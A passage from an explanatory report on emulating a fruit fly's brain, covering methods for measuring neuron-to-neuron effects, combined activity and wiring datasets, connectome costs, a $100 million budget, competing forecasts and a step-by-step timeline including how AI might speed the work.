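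If random flashes raise neuron X's activity by 4 units and neuron Y's by 2, X's measured effect on Y is 2/4, or 0.5. If X has no influence on Y but a hidden neuron drives both, the flashes will still raise X's activity by 4 units but leave Y's unchanged on average, so the measured effect is correctly zero.

The microscope must record Y's response before the signal travels further, or the estimate will include routes through other neurons. In Shiu and colleagues' model, a signal takes 1.8 milliseconds to cross a synapse, so it could cross two between samples taken 200 times a second. The simulations in the effectome study use one-millisecond steps. An effectome of direct connections would therefore need faster recordings than Schons's target, though from fewer neurons at a time.

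The connectome reduces the number of effects to measure. The brain has about 19 billion ordered pairs of neurons, but only about 0.01% of them, or roughly 2 million, share five or more synapses. Pospisil and colleagues start with a guess for every pair, which is proportional to the synapse count with a wide margin of error if the neurons are connected, and zero with a narrow margin if they are not. Enough data can override either guess, so the method could eventually detect an effect that travels by neuropeptide. In a simulated brain, these starting guesses cut the error at least tenfold. The simulation assumed a strong laser effect and little noise, and the researchers note that convergence can be slow in other conditions.

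### How many experiments an effectome would take

The team also used the connectome to decide which neurons to study first. They treated the brain as a simple network in which the wiring matrix turns each moment's activity into the next, and looked for its eigenvectors, which are patterns of activity that the matrix makes weaker or stronger without changing their shape. If the strongest pattern keeps 90% of its activity at each step, it has 35% left after ten steps. The thousandth pattern is about a tenth as strong, so it would keep only 9% after a single step.

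Each of the ten strongest patterns depends mostly on about 50 neurons. The next 90 involve about 500 neurons each, and the next 900 about 1,500 each. Pospisil and colleagues don't estimate the total number of experiments, but these sizes allow a rough calculation. The calculation assumes that every pair of neurons within a pattern must appear together in at least one experiment, and that one experiment can separately stimulate and record a fixed number of neurons.

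| Neurons per experiment | Ten strongest patterns | Next 90 | Next 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 17,100 | 1.6 million |
| 500 | 10 | 90 | 13,500 |
| 1,500 | 10 | 90 | 900 |

These are high estimates, because patterns share neurons and most pairs within a pattern aren't connected. But they cover only one pass through the neurons, and real experiments would need several flies each. The number of neurons per experiment matters most. With 50, a laboratory could study the strongest circuits but never finish the brain, while with 1,500, about a thousand experiments would cover the thousand strongest patterns.

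If whole-brain recording of single neurons became possible, researchers could repeat Randi and colleagues' worm experiment in flies, activating one neuron every 30 seconds. Activating each of the 140,000 neurons once would take 49 days of recording, split across nearly 100 flies at 12 hours each.

The effectome experiments need four techniques that nobody has yet combined in a fly: choosing a sparse set of neurons, recording their voltages, stimulating each one separately, and matching each one to the connectome. The results would also apply only to the fly's state at the time. Neurons affect one another differently in a hungry fly than in a fed one, so researchers would have to repeat at least some of the measurements in each state.

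### Activity and wiring from the same animal

A recording is most useful when the modeller knows exactly which neuron in the wiring diagram produced each signal. Flies differ in their wiring, so the surest way to match signals to neurons is to record from an animal and then map the same animal's brain. No one has yet made such a dataset for the whole brain of an adult fly. The best example to copy comes from the larval zebrafish, a transparent young fish with roughly 100,000 neurons.

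Researchers at Harvard, Janelia and Google began the fish project in 2019. After hundreds of trial runs, they recorded about 70,000 neurons in one fish while it responded to moving scenes, flashes and other visual stimuli. They then scanned its brain with an electron microscope. In March 2025 they published the recordings as ZAPBench, a public test in which programs predict the fish's future brain activity from its past activity. Schons estimates that the project cost more than $10 million and expects later ones to be much cheaper.

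The project has since combined its activity and wiring data, and Chen (2026), in *Connectivity and dynamics across an entire vertebrate brain*, reports that the team can look up both for most neurons in the fish's brain. Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire* describes the result as the first whole-brain connectome of a vertebrate. *Recurrent networks across inter- and intra- regions*, which apparently concerns the same fish, reports that automatic tracing and manual proofreading have made it possible to label synapses throughout the nervous system. The data are already good enough to test ideas about particular circuits, such as those for motor control.

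Related projects have covered less of the brain or combined fewer kinds of data. The Fish1.5 dataset, from Harvard, the Institut de la Vision and Konstanz, matches activity and wiring cell by cell in part of a fish's brain. Fish1, from Harvard and Google, covers a whole brain and spinal cord and marks which cells carry certain labels for excitatory or inhibitory neurons, but its release describes no recordings of activity.

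A fly version of the fish project would be a large advance, but it would not give modellers everything they need. The fish recording took about one image a second, which is far too slow to show spikes, although it produced 70,000 samples a second in total, at least four times as many as the best single-neuron recording from a fly. The fish also only watched and responded, so the data have the usual weakness of passive recordings. For an adult fly, researchers would also have to solve the problem of the air tubes without damaging the brain they planned to map.

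The fly larva might be an easier place to start. Lemon, Pulver and colleagues recorded from a larva's whole central nervous system 2 to 5 times a second, after removing it from the body (*Whole-central nervous system functional imaging in larval Drosophila*, 2015). In December 2026, The Transmitter's *New imaging combo uncovers expanded threat-processing network* described a study that combined recordings of whole-brain activity in larvae with electron microscopy and found previously unknown neurons that respond to threats.

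### Labelling molecules in a swollen brain

Electron microscope images show few of the molecules that determine how a neuron behaves. Expansion microscopy can reveal more of them. Researchers soak the dead tissue in a gel that swells when it takes up water, pushing the tissue's parts apart. An ordinary light microscope can't separate details closer than about 200 nanometres, but if the tissue swells 20-fold in each direction, it can separate details that were originally 10 nanometres apart. In 2024, Tian and colleagues expanded fly brains more than 40-fold.

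Researchers can then wash the tissue with glowing antibodies that each stick to one kind of protein. A connectome with labels for receptors, ion channels and gap-junction proteins would replace many guesses in present models. Nobody had made one by late 2025, according to Schons. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* proposes developing a method that detects at least 15 proteins in repeated rounds of staining. At 10 nanometres per point, each label would need about 80 terabytes of storage for one fly's brain, so 15 would need about 1.2 petabytes.

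These labels still come from a dead animal, so they can't show how a hunger signal changes from one minute to the next. A synapse's strength might be predictable from its structure, since Holler and colleagues found in 2021 that larger synapses in the mouse's cortex are stronger. Schons proposes using animals with both recordings and labelled maps to train computer programs to predict the activity of neurons nobody has recorded, an approach he calls speculative and unproven.

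Protein labels can also make neurons easier to trace. In a method called Bitbow, each fly neuron randomly switches five fluorescent colours on or off in three parts of the cell. These 15 switches give 2^15 − 1 = 32,767 visible combinations, or about one for every four neurons in the brain. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, uses 20 proteins, which allow about a million combinations. With random codes, roughly one fly neuron in eight would still share its code with another, but this matters little as long as neurons that touch have different codes.

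### Proofreading and the price of a connectome

The main cost of a connectome has been paying people to correct the tracing software's mistakes. In 2018, reconstructing one fly neuron took 11 hours of work on average. Better software has since cut this to 20 to 30 minutes, but a whole brain still takes decades of labour.

PATHFINDER, which Google Research released in May 2025, could remove most of the rest. Google trained the program on thousands of neurons that people had already checked. Before joining two fragments, it scores how well the result would match the branches, curves and proportions of a real neuron, and it rejects implausible joins. Schons calculates that a person using it could proofread 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue per hour, 84 times the 800 in an earlier estimate for the mouse.

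The fly's brain occupies about 40 million cubic micrometres. At the old rate, proofreading it would take 50,000 hours, or 25 years of full-time work, which is close to the 33 person-years that FlyWire took. At the new rate, it would take about 600 hours. If a year of work costs $150,000, the figure Schons uses in his budgets, the labour for a map like FlyWire would fall from about $5 million to $60,000. But the comparison is based on mouse tissue, and the fly's branches are finer, so the saving might be smaller.

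Estimates of the total price vary widely, mainly because some describe past projects and others assume that automation works.

| Estimate | Cost per neuron | Cost for 139,255 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Fly, Schons's guide | $214 | $30 million |
| Small animals, Schons's essay | $100 | $14 million |
| One more fly with molecular labels, Schons's budget | about $7 | $1 million |
| One more fly with nearly automatic proofreading, Schons's essay | a few dollars at most | low hundreds of thousands of dollars |

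The prices for one more fly also leave out much of the initial spending on microscopes and other equipment.

### What $100 million would pay for

Schons has published a budget for emulating an insect with up to a million neurons. It covers 50 animals over three years, with recordings, perturbations and a labelled connectome from each one.

| Item | Budget |
|---|---|
| Whole-brain recordings with perturbations, 50 animals | $25 million |
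| Connectomes of the same animals | $50 million |
| Virtual body and experiments on neuromodulators | $10 million |
| Growth and loss of connections | No estimate |
| Interacting neuromodulators | No estimate |
| Computers | Negligible |
| Reserve | $15 million |

The total is about $100 million, while Zanichelli and colleagues put it in the low hundreds of millions. Either would be a small sum for a large scientific project, but the budget depends heavily on cheap connectomes. Mapping 50 fly brains would cost about $1.5 billion at $214 per neuron, and $700 million even at $100 per neuron.

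The assumption about recordings is more doubtful. Nobody can yet record a whole adult fly brain at the level of single neurons. The budget would pay for many hours of recording from each fly, since it allows $500,000 per animal and Schons puts an hour at thousands to tens of thousands of dollars. But a team would also have to finish an animal about every three weeks, whereas the zebrafish project took years to produce one. Schons assumes that a single central organisation would do the work, which might well be faster than using many separate laboratories.

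The two items without an estimate, learning and the chemicals that change a fly's internal state, could also be expensive. Sceptics consider these the weakest parts of present models. Schons expects the 50 recordings to supply some of the necessary data, but says that more experiments, of unknown scope, will probably be needed.

A smaller project could test the riskiest assumptions first. If a team could record most of one fly's neurons while stimulating some of them, and then map the same brain, it would learn whether the other 49 flies in the larger project were worth paying for. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that recording and scanning 5 to 20 insects would cost $10 million or more, and that filling gaps in electrode recordings from flies would cost $1 million or more.

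## When it might be done: forecasts and their assumptions

Few people have published a date for emulating a fly, and most of the dates come from one small group. Schons gives the most specific date, which the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, repeats. The short summary of the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 is vaguer. According to The Decoder, Eon Systems has announced a date only for a mouse.

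| Forecaster | Published | What should exist | When | Stated conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schons | 2026 | A "well-validated and accurate" model of a brain with under a million neurons | In three to eight years, so 2029–2034 | About $100 million, automatic proofreading, recordings from much more of the brain |
| 2025 report's summary | With the report | An emulation of a brain that size | "Within the decade" | A project costing in the low hundreds of millions of dollars |
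| Allen Institute | May 2026 | Full emulations of zebrafish and fly brains | In three to eight years | None |
| Eon Systems | March 2026 | An emulation of a mouse brain | Within two years, so by early 2028 | None reported |

### What the forecasts promise

Schons based his range on dozens of conversations with experts and his own guesses from technological trends. He attaches no probability to it and doesn't give individual answers, so readers can't tell how much the experts disagreed. He also thinks the first success will most likely be a larval zebrafish, so the fly might come late in his range or after it.

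He also doesn't say which tests a "well-validated" model must pass. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), an essay about human brains written with help from the AI model Claude Opus 4.6, interprets his goal as a model whose synapses never change. Yet Schons's list of essential parts includes synapses that change with activity. A model with fixed synapses could be built years before one that learns, so the forecast is hard to judge without knowing which he means. "Within the decade" is also ambiguous, since it could mean before 2030 or within ten years.

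Eon's date for the mouse is far more ambitious than anyone else's date for the fly. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, 500 times as many as a fly, and nobody has mapped its whole brain. Schons describes a US government programme that aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. He expects the first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s, at a cost of about $1 billion, and only if emulating a smaller brain has worked first. So Eon must either have a much faster way to map a brain or use a looser definition of emulation than Schons does.

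For the fly, Andregg says only that the company plans to scan a brain and body together. But his co-founder, Alex Wissner-Gross, expects people to move their minds to computers in 5 to 10 years, according to TBPN Digest's *Dr. Alex Wissner-Gross on the first multi-behavior fruit fly brain upload* (2026), a rough interview summary that gets the company's name wrong.

Sceptical neuroscientists have mostly argued about what exists now and have not offered their own dates. Mineault wrote in September 2026 that "we have not uploaded flies". *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* (2026) reports that some neuroscientists accused Eon of gross misrepresentation. These statements are compatible with a fly emulation in 2032 or in 2080.

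Metaculus, a site where users estimate the chances of future events, has questions about emulating human brains but apparently none about a fly. Forecasters there gave a 1% chance to human mind uploading within five years of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work (will_aldred, 2024). *If and when the first whole human brain is successfully emulated* (Metaculus, 2019) is about what an hour of such an emulation would cost. In the middle half of the predicted range, the highest cost is 1,700 times the lowest, so the 40 forecasters evidently had little information to base their estimates on. Neither forecast reveals much about the fly, because a person has about 600,000 times as many neurons.

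### Who has a stake

Zanichelli and colleagues declare two competing interests. Shiu, who co-wrote the 2025 report and worked on Eon's virtual fly, owns shares in Eon. Schons owns the firm that coordinated the report and administered its funds. The Allen Institute's figure isn't an independent estimate either, because Anton Arkhipov, a scientist at the institute, is one of the report's five authors.

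The connections extend beyond the authors. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* thanks Andregg, Sandberg and the neuroscientist Konrad Kording, and Andregg lists Sandberg, Kording and OpenWorm among Eon's advisers. Some overlap is unavoidable, because fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, by the report's estimate. The report also thanks Mineault, who is not an optimist. Still, if several people in this circle agree on a date, that is only slightly better evidence than one of them proposing it.

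The need for funding could also encourage earlier forecasts. Eon was raising funds when Wissner-Gross gave his interview, and the 2025 report asks funders to support the field. A forecast of five years is more likely to attract funders than a forecast of forty. Critics can have interests too. Carboncopies, which wants brain emulation to succeed, warns in *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community* that viral claims bypass scientific rigour. It has reason to be strict, since exaggerated claims could discredit the whole field.

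### Which earlier hopes came true

Expectations about computing have proved largely correct. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom thought modest clusters could simulate a fly's brain with compartmental neurons, and a single GPU can now do it.

Mapping has often gone faster than expected. The 2025 report forecast several more years of tracing and proofreading for the BANC map, but it appeared in June 2026. People had checked some of its cells only roughly. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and cost billions of dollars in proofreading alone. Schons now thinks five years and $100 million might be enough, but that is also a forecast. The complete zebrafish connectome has been a little slower than expected. Schons expected it in 2026, and in September Januszewski and Jain still described the fully proofread version as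 "upcoming".

Hopes for models that work like the animal have fared much worse. Dalrymple expected someone to model the worm successfully by 2020, and OpenWorm has been trying since 2011, but there is still no validated model. *The case for emulating insect brains* (Collins, 2018) proposed biologically realistic models of entire insect nervous systems as a step towards modelling the human brain. The fly's wiring diagram has since become available, but no such model exists.

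Larger projects had similar trouble. The Blue Brain Project set out in 2005 to simulate a rodent's brain, and the European Union's Human Brain Project, which took up related goals in 2013, had roughly €1 billion to spend over a decade. In an essay on the website of the State of Brain Emulation Report, Schons concedes that several of Blue Brain's original goals "proved harder to reach than expected", but argues that conditions have changed because in 2005 there wasn't even a computational model of a worm. In fact, a Hiroshima group had released one in 2004, and the earliest dates from 1991. He is right that researchers now have far more data, but the worm's history suggests that decades can pass between a first model and a validated one.

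Recordings are probably the best guide to how soon validation could happen. A full recording of a fly's brain needs about 28 million samples a second, about 1,560 times as many as the best single-neuron recording of a fly so far, from 2023. The 2025 report's summary says that data collection has grown roughly fivefold per decade since the 1980s, while the full report estimates a hundredfold increase in neural recordings since 2008. The table extends both trends to 28 million samples a second, starting from either the 2023 fly recording or a 2024 recording of a million mouse neurons at two images a second.

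| Starting point | Shortfall | Fivefold per decade | Hundredfold per 17 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fly recording, 2023 | 1,560 times | 2069 | 2050 |
| Best mouse recording, 2024 | 14 times | 2040 | 2034 |

The earliest date assumes that the mouse method works equally well in a fly, whose brain is full of air tubes. Schons's range of 2029 to 2034 therefore depends on recordings improving faster than they have so far, or on a model that works without a full recording.

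### How much of the disagreement is about the standard

Andregg and Mineault disagree about whether someone has already uploaded a fly. They were describing largely the same kind of technology, so no experiment can settle the question until they agree on what "uploaded" means. Carboncopies has called for agreed definitions and success criteria, and Eon Systems says it is drafting a framework for specifying how faithful an emulation is.

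The table shows when people holding three different positions would expect a model to pass each of the tests described earlier. Each entry is the first of the years 2030, 2035 and 2050 by which they would expect a pass. Most entries are inferences, because nobody has published separate forecasts for each test.

| Test | Eon Systems | Schons | Sceptics of simple models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reflex | Already passed (sourced) | Already passed (sourced) | Already passed (inferred) |
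| Many behaviours in a closed loop | 2030 (inferred) | 2035 (date sourced, test inferred) | 2050 (inferred) |
| Activity matches recordings across the brain | 2030 (inferred) | 2035 (date sourced, test inferred) | 2050 (inferred) |
| Correct effects of silencing and activating neurons across the brain | 2030 (inferred) | 2035 (date sourced, test inferred) | 2050 (inferred) |
| Learning over days | 2035 (inferred) | 2035 (inferred from his list of parts) | After 2050 (inferred) |
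| Matches one particular fly | 2035 (inferred) | 2050 (inferred) | After 2050 (inferred) |

The Eon column is extrapolated from the company's dates for mice and human minds, which only make sense if the fly comes first. Schons explicitly excludes emulations of individual animals from his forecast, because he expects the first emulations to combine data from many animals. The sceptics' column is the least certain. It assumes that researchers will have to measure many of the omitted chemicals and cell properties, and that this will take decades.

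The three positions agree about reflexes, so "a computer model of a fly's brain that reproduces some behaviour" is no longer a forecast. Their dates for the entries in the middle of the table differ by perhaps 20 years. That difference depends on a biological question, which is whether adding a few variables can correct a coarse model or whether each new behaviour will require new measurements.

Recent work on walking slightly favours earlier dates for the closed-loop test. 许 (2026) reports in *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* that Mason McGill of the Janelia research campus presented a machine-learning model at the Society for Neuroscience meeting in November 2026. The model links the nerve cord's wiring to a detailed virtual body. The team connected each of 96 leg muscles to the motor neurons that contract it, and thousands of bristles and other sensors to their sensory neurons. When the virtual fly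 walked left or right, a group of descending neurons showed activity similar to that in living flies. Activating those neurons while the virtual fly walked forward made it turn.

This is closer to a test of cause and effect than a video of a walking fly is, and the model uses muscles instead of a ready-made walking controller. But it covers only a small part of what flies do, and a trained model still needs to be compared with rewired controls. Helen Yang, a neuroscientist in Oregon who helped build the connectome the model uses, called the approach very promising and was waiting for the team to release the model.

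A forecasting site could remove much of the ambiguity by asking, "Before 2035, will a model of a fly's brain and nerve cord predict the effects of silencing 100 cell types, none of them used to fit the model, as accurately as results from one group of flies predict those from another?" Andregg, Schons and Mineault could each give a probability, and their forecasts could be compared with the outcome in 2035.

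### What AI could speed up

AI already speeds up much of the computer work, such as proofreading connectomes and fitting models. Programming has also become much quicker. 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！谷歌十年画出果蝇大脑，硕士生用GPT-6两天让它沙盒起飞* (2026) describes how Evan Smith, a graduate student at Georgia Tech, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to put the male connectome into a virtual fly in the game Minecraft. He showed the result two days after the publication of the map, which had taken ten years to make. His project didn't require anyone to compare the virtual fly with a living one, which is the slow part of building an emulation.

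Some forecasters expect AI to match top human researchers before 2030. Schons doubts this would shorten the schedule much. He argues that an emulation needs dozens of interdependent steps, and that the slowest involve handling tissue, where chemistry and physics limit the speed. The work also relies on laboratory skills that take people years to learn. AI might even reveal new obstacles sooner, such as a model needing hundreds of molecular labels instead of a few.

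His argument is strong for the next few years but weaker if AI becomes much more capable. Chemistry sets a minimum time, but *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that the chemical preparation of even a human brain would take only several weeks. Failed attempts take up most of the time in a project like the zebrafish one, which needed hundreds of attempts. An AI that chose better experiments, or supervised many in parallel, could reduce this time without speeding up any chemical reaction.

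The same essay estimates that if AGI arrived tomorrow, emulating a human brain would take about six months with nearly everything going right, and more plausibly over a year, with some $10 billion of equipment. By this reasoning a fly would take less time, because its brain is vastly smaller and researchers can get as many flies as they want. The essay's main uncertainty is learning. Present methods for imaging synapses in fine detail destroy the brain, so nobody can watch the same synapses change over several days at that resolution. Tests of learning and hunger also take as long as the animal takes to learn or get hungry.

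Even a very intelligent program can't determine which of two sets of parameters is right if both fit the recordings equally well. But it can work out which neuron researchers would need to silence to tell them apart. This may be its most valuable contribution, because one well-chosen experiment could replace many uninformative ones.

### A timeline, step by step

A rough schedule shows how much these arguments matter. Suppose a well-funded team starts in January 2027 and does the steps one after another. The scanning time below is based on the male fly's nervous system, which seven microscopes took about a year to scan. The other durations are guesses.

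| Step | Years at the bench | Years at the computer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop a way to record single neurons across the whole brain | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Record flies while stimulating their neurons | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Prepare and scan the same brains | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Trace and proofread the wiring | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fit the model | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Test its predictions on new flies and correct it | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
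| **Total** | **5.5** | **2.5** | **8** |

Developing the recording method takes longest. Three years is optimistic, because the zebrafish team took about six years to publish its recordings, even with a transparent animal. If developing the method for the fly also took six years, the whole project would take 11 years instead of 8.

If AI made all the computer work ten times faster, that work would take three months instead of 2.5 years, but the whole project would still take 5.75 years. Speeding up the computer work further could save at most another three months, so speeding up the bench work would then matter more. If the bench work also went twice as fast, the project would take three years.

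The schedule assumes that the first complete model passes its tests, which has rarely happened in this field. If the model failed because the data lacked something important, such as receptor types or the effects of hunger, the team would have to repeat every step except developing the recording method.

| Assumption about AI | Finished if the first model passes | Finished if the team needs a second round |
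|---|---|---|
| No further help | Start of 2035 | Start of 2040 |
| Computer work ten times faster | Autumn 2032 | End of 2035 |
| Bench work twice as fast as well | Start of 2030 | Autumn 2031 |

A team could save some time by scanning one fly while recording the next. A late start would delay the project, though, and Schons names no funder for the $100 million it would cost. His range of 2029 to 2034 is therefore reachable, but only if funding comes soon and either one round is enough or AI speeds up the lab work considerably.

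The dates would change most if the existing maps and recordings were enough. The team could then go straight to fitting and testing, which would take 2.5 years, or a little over one year if the computer work were much faster. This best case for Eon's approach requires a model fitted to today's sparse recordings to predict the effects of silencing neurons that nobody has recorded. So far, researchers have shown this only for a few well-studied circuits.
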